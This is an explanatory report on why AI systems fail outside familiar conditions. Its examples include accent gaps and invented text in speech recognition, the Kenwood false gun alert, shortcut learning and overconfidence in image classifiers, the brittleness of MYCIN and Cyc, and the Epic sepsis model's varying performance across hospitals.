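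The gap reached 41.4 percentage points between native and non-native speakers, 16.1 between age groups, and 11.7 between male and female speakers. Regional accents usually mattered much less, except among older Dutch people, where the recognisers did worst on speakers from the southern edge of the country. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training data contain enough regional variation for the models to learn it.

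A regional accent may raise the error rate in one language but not in another, depending on the training data. Weilinghoff (2025), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that most versions of Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, made fewer errors on Scottish English than on Nigerian English. The 41.4-point gap does not measure accent alone, because most of the non-native adults were beginners, who also hesitate and use unusual grammar.

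A speaker's first language also matters. Roll and Graham (2025), in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested ten recognisers on more than 300 varieties of English. NVIDIA's Canary-1B had an error rate of about 10% for people whose first language was tonal, such as Mandarin or Vietnamese, where a change of pitch can turn one word into another. The rate was around 5.5% for people whose first language, like English, relies on stress. Roll and Graham think that habits of rhythm and pitch from a first language may carry over into a speaker's English, but they didn't test this separately.

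### Do the gaps close over time?

Developers often hope that larger models and more training data will solve such problems without special attention to any accent. Metzger and colleagues tested this by running 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared the accent that had the highest average error rate with a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British.

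The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 points across the eight sets, and it shrank significantly over the period in only two of them. One of the two covers accents from Britain and Ireland. In that set, the gap widened again with the latest releases, and with the newest system, Meta's Omnilingual of November 2025, it was 9.2 points, equal to the average for the whole period.

Error rates for the standard accents mostly stayed low from one system to the next, while those for other accents could jump. The largest jump, 65 points, was between a version of Whisper and Meta's later MMS system, for people whose first language is Nkore, which is spoken in Uganda. MMS is a separate system that Meta built to cover more than 1,000 languages. The jump therefore shows that a newer recogniser can be worse for a particular accent, but not that any one product became worse.

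Metzger and colleagues picked the worst accent in each set, so the gap for a typical accent is smaller. Two of the sets come from the same source, one of unscripted speech and one of reading. The results for the unscripted set also depend on a single recording by one of the researchers, which represents all mainstream American speakers.

Zhang and colleagues tested Microsoft's Dutch recogniser in June 2024 and again in July 2025, on five groups of speakers and four kinds of speech. The later version was worse in 19 of the 20 combinations, while Microsoft's Flemish recogniser hardly changed. The gap in error rates between non-native adults and native teenagers narrowed in three of the four kinds of speech. In two of those three, it narrowed only because the teenagers' error rate rose more than the adults' did.

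A gap can also grow by one measure while shrinking by another. Roll and Graham report that recognisers with fewer errors on native English tend to have a larger relative gap, which is the non-native error rate minus the native rate, divided by the native rate. They combine several collections with different recording conditions, but one of these, the Speech Accent Archive, gives a cleaner comparison because everybody reads the same paragraph. The table shows their results on the archive for three sizes of Whisper, with the last two columns calculated from the error rates.

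| Whisper model | Native speakers | Non-native speakers | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 3.6% | 11.9% | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Medium | 1.0% | 4.6% | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Large | 0.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 | 4.7 |

A non-native speaker who wants to dictate a letter is better off with the large model, because she has about a third as many errors to correct. The ratio between the two groups' error rates matters more when people are compared by their transcripts, as when an employer uses software to score recorded job interviews. Roll and Graham say that progress in accuracy can make inequities worse. That is true of the ratio, but on this archive the larger models reduced both groups' errors and narrowed the difference between their error rates.

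### Which transcript is correct?

A word error rate also depends on what counts as the right transcript. Mei and colleagues studied this question with people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. In one of their examples, a speaker makes several false starts before he says that some people "were having a ball". A human transcriber could write down every "um", fragment and repetition, or only the sentence the speaker was trying to say.

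Mei and colleagues scored six commercial services against five versions of the correct transcript, from verbatim to heavily cleaned. OpenAI's Whisper did significantly better than Amazon's service with minimal cleaning but significantly worse with extensive cleaning. The choice of transcript changed the average error rates for people with aphasia by no more than 2 points, which was enough to reverse the order of the two services. Six people with aphasia who answered a survey all preferred the most heavily cleaned version, but a speech therapist tracking a patient's recovery might need a transcript that keeps the stumbles.

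If the reference transcript has a dialect form such as "he a pastor" and the recogniser writes "he's a pastor", the formula counts an error. The change may not matter to a journalist who wants a tidy quotation, but it might matter to a linguist or a court. Researchers often standardise spellings such as "gonna" and "going to" before they count errors, and Mei and colleagues warn that this may erase features that carry meaning in some communities.

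Technical settings can affect the error rate even more than the reference does. Zhang and colleagues first got error rates between 23.0% and 37.4% from one version of Whisper, although another team had reported 13.3% to 20.5% for the same version on the same collection of speech. The other team had given Whisper recordings several minutes long, while Zhang and colleagues had cut theirs into single utterances. When they rejoined the pieces, the average error rate fell by about 12 points, probably because the decoder had more context. Both sets of results are valid, since voice assistants handle short commands and lecture transcribers handle long speech, but a buyer would learn little about which recogniser is better by comparing a result from short clips with one from long recordings.

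### Text that nobody spoke

Recognisers sometimes add whole phrases that have no basis in the recording, which researchers call hallucinations. Mei and colleagues quote a case from earlier work in which a speaker said he had caught a serious virus, and Whisper added that he took "Hyperactivated Antibiotics".

Word error rate is a poor measure of this problem because it counts errors without weighing how serious they are. If a patient speaks 100 words and the recogniser misspells three names, the rate is 3%. The rate is the same if the recogniser gets all 100 words right but adds "and took penicillin" at the end, although this second transcript could mislead a doctor far more seriously. It also reads smoothly, so a reader would have to listen to the recording to notice the added words.

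Among the transcripts Mei and colleagues collected in October 2023, only Whisper's contained invented text. They confirmed 56 cases, at least 0.9% of the files, and 53 involved people with aphasia. Invented text was more likely in recordings with a larger share of silence. Zhang and colleagues later found it in transcripts from Google's Chirp 2 as well. Chirp 2 had the lowest error rates of all the systems on their typical speakers, but it added a great deal of invented text for a man with severe dysarthria, a condition that makes speech hard to understand. Some settings also caused a newer version of Whisper to invent so much text on long Dutch recordings that its error rate exceeded 100%.

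The two factors from the traditional design suggest why a system might invent text. When the audio is silent or unclear, it fits many transcripts about equally well, so the system chooses the most likely text. A decoder that has learned to continue sentences may then continue one that the speaker has finished. This is only a plausible account, because nobody can read from the model's parameters why it invented particular words.

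Some medical tools already use these recognisers. Mei and colleagues cite reporting by Burke and Schellmann (2024), who found that Nabla, a tool based on Whisper, had transcribed more than 7 million doctor's visits.

### What the errors cost and what reduces them

Medical conversations are hard for speech recognisers to transcribe, even when the recognisers don't add made-up text. *Decoding disparities* (2024) evaluated four systems on conversations between nurses and Black and white patients at home. The most accurate, Amazon's general service, had an average word error rate of 59% and a median of 39%, so some very bad transcripts must have pulled up the average. Patients often answer nurses' questions in fewer than five words, and on utterances that short the service's error rate was 86%, mainly because it assigned words to the wrong speaker.

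Recognition errors can also waste users' time and upset them. In Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias*, a writer describes saying her name to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, three times as "Clow-dia" before she gave in and said "Claw-dee-ah". She has since stopped using Siri. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) found that recognition errors made African American users feel like outsiders. People who change their speech or give up rarely tell the company, so it may not learn about the errors.

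The most direct remedy is to train on speech from the people concerned. Shekoufandeh, Boersma and van den Bosch (2025), in *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper*, trained Whisper further on speech from groups that ordinary collections underrepresent. Its error rate fell by 81% for native-speaking children, 65% for older native speakers, 72% for non-native children and 67% for non-native adults. These reductions are relative, so an 81% fall would lower a 50% error rate to 9.5%. The study used a single collection of speech, so the improvement might be smaller on recordings made elsewhere.

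Suitable recordings may already exist but lack dialect labels. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes using a second model to pick out speech that sounds like African American English, which developers then use for further training. This lowered the error rate for that variety by 7.7% and the gap between it and mainstream American English by 38.9%, both in relative terms. The percentage for the gap can be much larger because the gap is smaller than the error rate itself. For example, if the error rates were initially 12.5% and 10%, lowering the first by 7.7% would bring it to about 11.5% and shrink the gap from 2.5 points to about 1.5.

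More data or better training methods don't help all speakers equally. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) tested several methods on a Dutch recogniser trained on adult speech. Playing training recordings slightly faster or slower to add variety improved results for native speakers, including children and teenagers, but not for non-native speakers. Hiding random parts of the sound pattern during training helped non-native speakers most. Overall, methods that relied on native speakers reading aloud improved results for those speakers but worsened them for others, which widened the gaps between groups.

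## Why do image systems misread ordinary scenes?

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a security camera at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, filmed 16-year-old Taki Allen waiting for a lift home after football practice. He had been eating crisps. Software that searches the school's camera images for guns raised an alert, and 19 minutes later the police arrived, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. Allen says they found only the crisp packet.

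### One wrong alert and several human decisions

The software, Gun Detect, is made by the Virginia company Omnilert. It looks for objects that resemble firearms and estimates how likely a threat is (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Any image that scores above a set threshold goes to Omnilert's monitoring staff. A spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the staff forwarded the Kenwood image to the school district because they thought it closely resembled a gun in someone's hand.

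According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7.04 p.m., and by 7.06 two district safety officials and a police official had looked at it and cancelled it. But the principal had received the alert too, and at 7.17 she reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol arrived at 7.23.

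Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture, which could make a user miss the later cancellation message. She said she noticed that message only after police had cleared the school grounds.

Allen and three friends whom the police also handcuffed sued Omnilert, the county and several officials in November 2026. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places the cancellation after the search, but the students' complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, places it before the search, as the district does. The students' lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, a claim no court has yet examined. On either account, the software made a mistake, Omnilert's staff repeated it, and the police came even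 though three officials had already corrected it.

It is less clear what the software reacted to. Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it. The inspector general said the position and angle of Allen's hand looked threatening, rather than the bag itself, because he held something near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. The police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. Outsiders can't judge for themselves because Omnilert declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy, according to The Baltimore Banner.

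Omnilert's choice of threshold also matters. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* quotes the company as saying that it built the system to send anything that could be a firearm to human reviewers, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. A lower threshold means the system misses fewer guns but raises more false alarms. The students' lawyer says there are 12 false alarms a day in the county. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so on these figures each camera would raise a false alarm only about once in 26 months, but somebody still has to check 12 every day. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police.

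Such a system can also miss a real gun. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* describes a lawsuit alleging that Omnilert's system failed to detect the handgun used in a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025. The complaint quotes a schools spokesman as saying the gunman was not close enough for an accurate reading.

Human reviewers don't reliably catch the false alarms. Analysts at ZeroEyes, another maker of gun detectors, are supposed to confirm each detection before the company notifies a school. Yet a Florida middle school went into lockdown over a student with a clarinet, as Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*.

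Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part in the alert. The inspector general found no bias and noted that the software analyses moving objects, not a person's race or gender. That reason doesn't rule out bias, because the speech recognisers in the American studies weren't given a speaker's race either, and they still made more errors for Black speakers. Checking the gun detector for a similar disparity would require comparing its false-alarm rates for Black and white students, and the Banner's account of the findings mentions no such comparison.

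### Cows on the beach

Both official explanations of the Kenwood alert involve things that are not part of a gun, such as the light or the angle of a hand. If most people with guns in the training pictures hold one hand near the hip, a model could learn to rely partly on the hand's position. Nobody outside Omnilert knows whether this happened, but researchers have found many image models that rely on such shortcuts.

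Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a deliberately simple example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers put stars where the moons had been, it called them moons. It had learned to classify the objects by position, which fitted the training pictures just as well as classifying them by shape.

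A model may also learn the right feature and still fail, because it combines that feature with a shortcut. Imagine a collection with equal numbers of cows and camels, in which 95% of the cows but only 5% of the camels stand on grass. Grass then favours "cow" by 19 to 1. Let the animal's shape favour the right answer by 9 to 1, since some animals are far away or half hidden. If a model treats the two clues as independent, it multiplies the odds:

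cow on grass: 19 × 9 = 171 to 1 for "cow"

cow on sand: (1/19) × 9 = 9 to 19, or about 32% for "cow"

An image model that uses grass to recognise cows is almost certain about a cow in a meadow but labels the same cow a camel when it is on a beach. The grass was a useful cue in training because it lowered the average error on the training images.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) found that a commercial image-tagging service gave the label "cow" a score of 0.99 for a cow on an alpine pasture. For cows on a beach, the service's top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

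They then measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals, so every picture from one location has nearly the same background. They trained a classifier on pictures from some locations and tested it on other pictures from those locations and on pictures from new locations. It got 19% wrong at the familiar locations and 41% wrong at the new ones.

When the researchers cropped the pictures closely around the animals, removing most of the background, the error rates fell sharply, to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones. The background can't be the only cause of the gap, because the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. A new location also has different light, camera angles and species mix.

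### Poses, rooms and weather

Many of the best-known experiments on unfamiliar images used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. By the late 2010s, good classifiers chose the right category for about three-quarters of its test photographs. Researchers then changed one ordinary thing at a time to see how much of that accuracy remained.

In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn, Li and colleagues rendered three-dimensional computer models of familiar objects, such as a school bus, at many angles and positions. Google's Inception-v3 image classifier recognised the objects in their usual poses but misclassified them in 97% of all the poses tried. For example, it classified a school bus on its side as a snowplough. Two other classifiers trained on ImageNet also failed on more than 99% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified, so a vote among the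 three would have corrected few of these errors.

The 97% failure rate is for all the ways an object can face, including many that a driver will never see, so it doesn't mean that the classifier failed on 97% of real buses. But people photograph buses upright and from the side or front, so a classifier has few examples of an overturned bus, though a car's camera may come across one after a crash.

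*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) examined how settings and viewpoints affect image classifiers. Photographs on the internet tend to show a chair upright, in a dining room, from standing height. Barbu and colleagues paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The resulting dataset has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. On those 113, classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

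Borji (2020) reanalyzed ObjectNet and pointed out that many of its photographs contain several objects, so a classifier might be marked wrong for correctly naming a table when the label was the teapot on it. When he cropped the pictures around the intended object, he recovered 10 to 15 points of the lost accuracy, but most of the drop remained.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) studied picture quality in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They used software to add 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's test photographs, including blur, snow, fog and the blocky marks left by heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. This set is called ImageNet-C. Some kinds of damage are harder than others, so they divided a classifier's error by that of AlexNet, a famous classifier from 2012, on the same kind of damage:

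CE = (sum of the classifier's error rates over five levels) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates over five levels)

This ratio averaged 77% over the 15 kinds for ResNet-50, a classifier from 2015. The improvement reflects ResNet-50's much lower error rate on undamaged photographs. Its error rate rose from about 24% on clean pictures to about 61% on damaged ones, and this 37-point rise was slightly larger than AlexNet's. Classifiers had become more accurate without becoming less sensitive to bad weather. However, the snow and fog were artificial, and real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

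Classifiers can also misread unaltered photographs. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected 7,500 such photographs of 200 ordinary kinds of object, a set known as ImageNet-A. ("Adversarial" usually describes inputs that an attacker has altered.) ResNet-50 labelled a fox squirrel a sea lion and a dragonfly a manhole cover, each with 99% confidence.

The researchers kept only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, so its failure on them doesn't show how common such photographs are. DenseNet-121, a classifier with a different design that they did not use for the selection, provides better evidence. It got only about 2% of the photographs right. The two classifiers had learned from the same pictures and presumably relied on many of the same shortcuts.

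### Why the system sounds sure

A classifier's confidence score comes from a formula called softmax. The network first gives each category a raw score, which can be any number. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and then divides each result by their sum so that they add up to 100%:

confidence in category i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all categories)

Suppose a classifier that knows only cats, dogs and horses gives a photograph the scores 4, 1 and 0. To turn these into percentages, it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and divides each result by their sum, 58.3. Its confidence in "cat" is 54.6 / 58.3, or about 94%. A photograph of a teapot may produce the same scores, and the classifier will again report 94% for "cat", because the formula divides 100% among the three categories and leaves nothing for "none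 of these".

Softmax also discards information that might have served as a warning. Subtracting 10 from every score gives −6, −9 and −10, but the confidence is still 94%, because each power shrinks by the same factor and that factor cancels in the division. The first set of scores might mean that the photograph strongly resembles a cat, and the second that it resembles nothing the classifier knows, but looks slightly more like a cat than a horse. A user who sees only the percentage can't distinguish the two.

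Training tends to push the confidence up. The usual loss for a classifier is −ln(p), where p is its confidence in the right answer. If the picture really shows a cat, the scores 4, 1 and 0 give a loss of 0.066. If training doubles the scores to 8, 2 and 0, the confidence rises to 99.7% and the loss falls to 0.003, even though accuracy doesn't improve because the answer was already right.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that networks of the time were overconfident even on familiar kinds of picture. Among answers with 90% confidence, for example, fewer than 90% might be right. They largely corrected this by dividing all the scores by one number, which they chose using held-out examples. If "cat" scores 4 and the other two labels score 1 and 0, dividing the scores by 2 lowers the confidence in "cat" from 94% to about 74%. But the choice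 of number depends on the held-out examples, so it may be quite wrong for teapots if those examples include none.

The complaint in the Kenwood case says the alert had a 90% confidence rating. Omnilert may calculate its rating in some other way. But if ratings that high are common, they can hardly be the probability that somebody needs to call the police, since fewer than 1% of the county's alerts led to that.

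### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers want a system to detect inputs unlike its training examples, so that it can withhold an answer or refer the input to a person. A detector gives each input a score, which should be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones, and rejects any input that scores below a threshold.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) tested the simplest way to detect errors and unfamiliar inputs, the classifier's softmax confidence, in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It worked better than chance because classifiers are, on average, less confident about unfamiliar pictures. But it can't catch confident mistakes, such as a teapot classified as "cat" with 94% confidence.

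Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed an alternative in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They skip the division that discards information and take the logarithm of the sum of the powers:

ln(e^4 + e^1 + e^0) = 4.07

ln(e^−6 + e^−9 + e^−10) = −5.93

This number clearly separates the two photographs, although softmax gives both 94%. Other detectors compare the network's internal description of a picture with its descriptions of the training pictures, and reject a picture that is far from all of them. These methods often work well when the unfamiliar inputs are very different from the training pictures, such as house numbers shown to an animal classifier. They work less well on a new breed of dog or an unusual tool.

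A separate model trained to estimate how probable each picture is, so that improbable ones can be rejected, can still let unfamiliar pictures through. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained such models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers higher probabilities than the photographs they had learned from. One reason is that house numbers have smoother, plainer surfaces, and the models gave high probability to plain pictures of any kind.

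When unfamiliar inputs are rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a wildlife project receives 10,000 photographs a day, ten of which show species that its classifier never learned. If the detector flags 90% of those ten and 5% of the rest, it sends staff nine photographs of unfamiliar species and about 500 ordinary ones each day. Fewer than 2% of the photographs they check show an unfamiliar species.

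Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no method can succeed in general at detecting unfamiliar inputs without assumptions about what those inputs are like. For instance, if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same, any threshold must get some of them wrong. This may explain the error at Kenwood. A hand at hip height holding a small dark object might closely resemble the training pictures of guns. If so, a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have accepted the image as familiar.

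### What newer models have solved

Most of the classifiers in these experiments learned from about 1.3 million photographs. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million pictures from the internet with the text that accompanied them. Google's CoCa followed in 2022. The table gives the share of photographs that each model classified correctly, according to the papers that introduced CLIP (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and CoCa (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Neither model had special training on ImageNet's categories for these tests.

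| Test | ResNet-101 (2015) | CLIP (2021) | CoCa (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 86.3% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 82.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 90.2% |

CLIP does no better than the older classifier on ImageNet, but it scores more than twice as high on photographs of objects in unusual rooms or from unusual viewpoints, and it classifies most of the "natural adversarial" photographs correctly. These tests are therefore no longer very hard for the best models.

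The new models may have improved because they learned better rules, or only because their training pictures included more overturned chairs. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared the possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* and found that the variety of the training pictures explained most of CLIP's advantage, while the accompanying text and the size of the collection explained little. This suggests that CLIP does better on pictures unlike those ResNet-101 was trained on because its own training pictures included more like them. CLIP could still misread pictures that are rare even on the internet.

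Researchers have since looked for pictures that are misread by vision-language models, which accept images along with text and answer questions about them. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, asked four of these models whether two circles overlap, how often two lines cross and which letter in a word has a ring around it. People find these questions trivial, but the models averaged about 58% accuracy, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached about 78%. Few pictures online have captions that give the number of times two lines cross, so training did little to teach the models to count crossings.

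Familiar objects can be even harder if somebody has altered them. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on edited pictures of well-known things, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe or a dog with a fifth leg. Strong models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted the stripes or legs correctly in the original pictures but in only 17% of the altered ones. About three-quarters of their wrong answers were the usual number, such as four for the dog.

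This resembles the speech recogniser that writes the likelier word when the sound is unclear. A model's training data contains many dogs with four legs, in text as well as pictures, and that learned association can outweigh the visual evidence of a fifth leg. Removing the backgrounds raised accuracy by about 21 points, which gives this explanation some support, presumably because the picture then looked less like a typical photograph of a dog. A factory inspector who uses such a model to find the one bottle with two labels could face much the same problem.

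Newer models had improved by early 2026 but had not caught up with people. *BabyVision* (2026) tested models on 388 questions that require almost no language, such as following one line through a tangle or finding the shape that differs slightly from the others. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7%, against 94.1% for adults, and did worse than six-year-olds. Companies have released considerably stronger models since then, so the gap may well be smaller now.

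## What happens when a system is used outside the task it was built for?

The classifier that labels a teapot "cat" can output only the three labels its designers chose. It gives every picture one of those labels, whatever the user wanted to know.

The courier model is just as limited. Suppose a new employee weighs a 2 kg parcel on a scale that shows pounds, and types in 4.4. The model multiplies by 3 and predicts a charge of £13.20 instead of £6. Nothing about the number 4.4 shows that it stands for pounds, and many parcels weigh 4.4 kg, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would accept it.

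### MYCIN and the cholera patient

Programmers met this problem long before today's trained models. The expert systems they built in the 1970s and 1980s applied rules taken from human specialists. One of the best known, MYCIN, advised physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Physicians answered its questions about symptoms and laboratory results, and it recommended antibiotics using the rules that matched their answers. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reports that MYCIN, when used as intended, scored better than practising physicians and about as well as experts in bacterial diseases.

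He also describes what happened when someone told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines. It recommended two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of fluid loss long before then. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs but not illness or death, so it could only choose a drug, even though the physician's goal was to keep the patient alive.

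In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy lists other information a hospital might want that MYCIN couldn't provide, such as when the patient would be ready to go home or what might go wrong if he took penicillin.

MYCIN rejected words that were missing from its vocabulary. If a user named a bacterium discovered after the program was finished, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, it returned "unrecognized response". But the cholera case contained no unrecognized words.

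McCarthy called expert systems "brittle", meaning they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended and usually didn't recognise their own limits. His use of the word is closer to narrow competence than to what "brittleness" means now.

### A store of common sense

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quoted McCarthy's complaint in *CYC*. They argued that people fall back on general knowledge when their specialist knowledge runs out, but that expert systems had no such knowledge. A doctor with no experience of cholera, for example, still knows that people die without water. As a remedy, Lenat and colleagues planned to spend a decade writing general knowledge down in a form a computer could reason with.

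Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how Cyc's staff read ordinary texts and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. One example was "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, and that it would refer to the barn if "head" were changed to "roof". So the staff recorded that horses have heads and barns have roofs, and made each statement as general as they could while keeping it normally true ("animals have heads"). By 2023 they had spent 2,000 person-years on tens of millions of statements.

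Cyc combines these statements in chains, often a hundred steps long. Most of the statements hold only by default, which makes long chains risky. If each of 100 steps held 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Cyc also had a general reasoning method that could in principle handle any question, but it was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out when they reached it. The team switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper. Cyc now relies on more than 1,100 specialised methods, including one that balances chemical equations.

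Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, concludes that the project failed. It cost about $200 million, and Lenat expected Cyc eventually to learn by itself from ordinary text, but it never did. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) is more sympathetic to the idea, but describes Cyc's reception outside its own company, Cycorp, as lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed to outsiders. Cycorp now markets Cyc to hospitals for setting billing levels and contesting denied insurance claims, a task about as narrow as MYCIN's.

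Lenat may still have been right that expert systems lacked common sense. Language models have since learned a good deal of it from text, without anyone writing it as rules. A current model will normally mention fluids when asked how to treat cholera.

### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

The physician with the cholera patient needed help with a task MYCIN wasn't built for. A system can also fail at its intended task when people use it in a new place or on a different population. The best-documented example is a sepsis alarm.

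Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

The usual measure of such a model is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the cases it catches against its false alarms. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

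Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

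Some of the disagreement was about what the model was supposed to predict. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. Hospitals use those codes to get paid, and they are a poor guide to when a patient became ill. The model also used antibiotic prescriptions as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards is no use as an early warning, though it may well match the eventual bill. The hospitals were therefore using the model for a different task, as well as in a different place, from the one it was built for.

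Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an AUC range of 0.47 to 0.83 for independent tests, so in at least one of them the model did worse than random guessing. The systematic review found a pooled AUC of 0.65, but also that 99.7% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. A hospital therefore can't use the pooled figure to predict how well the model will work on its own patients.

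Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had each trained it locally. They set the alarm threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

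| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across those sites. This time the independent results matched or exceeded Epic's own (0.83 to 0.86), except for Michigan's, which was slightly lower.

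The model's performance still depends heavily on the hospital using it. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. Wong and colleagues think sepsis is easier to predict when it begins before the patient reaches hospital. Michigan and Oregon also treat more complicated patients.

The share of correct alarms can change even if the model separates sick from healthy patients equally well everywhere. Let p be the proportion of patients who develop sepsis, s the share of them that the model flags, and f the share of other patients that it flags by mistake. The proportion of flagged patients who really develop sepsis is

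sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

In Oregon, s was 0.60, f was 0.12 and p was 0.064, which gives about 25%, close to the measured figure. With the same s and f but MetroHealth's p of 0.018, the result would be 8%. MetroHealth did better than that because its f was 0.04.

These results may slightly overstate the model's performance. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for infection), and an alarm may have prompted those orders. They found no rise in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely. Even on these results, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis in the next 12 hours. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

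### When no data could support the task

Retraining helped with sepsis because a patient's records contain signs of the illness. For some tasks, the input doesn't contain the information the system needs. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls these impossible tasks, such as inferring people's character from their appearance.

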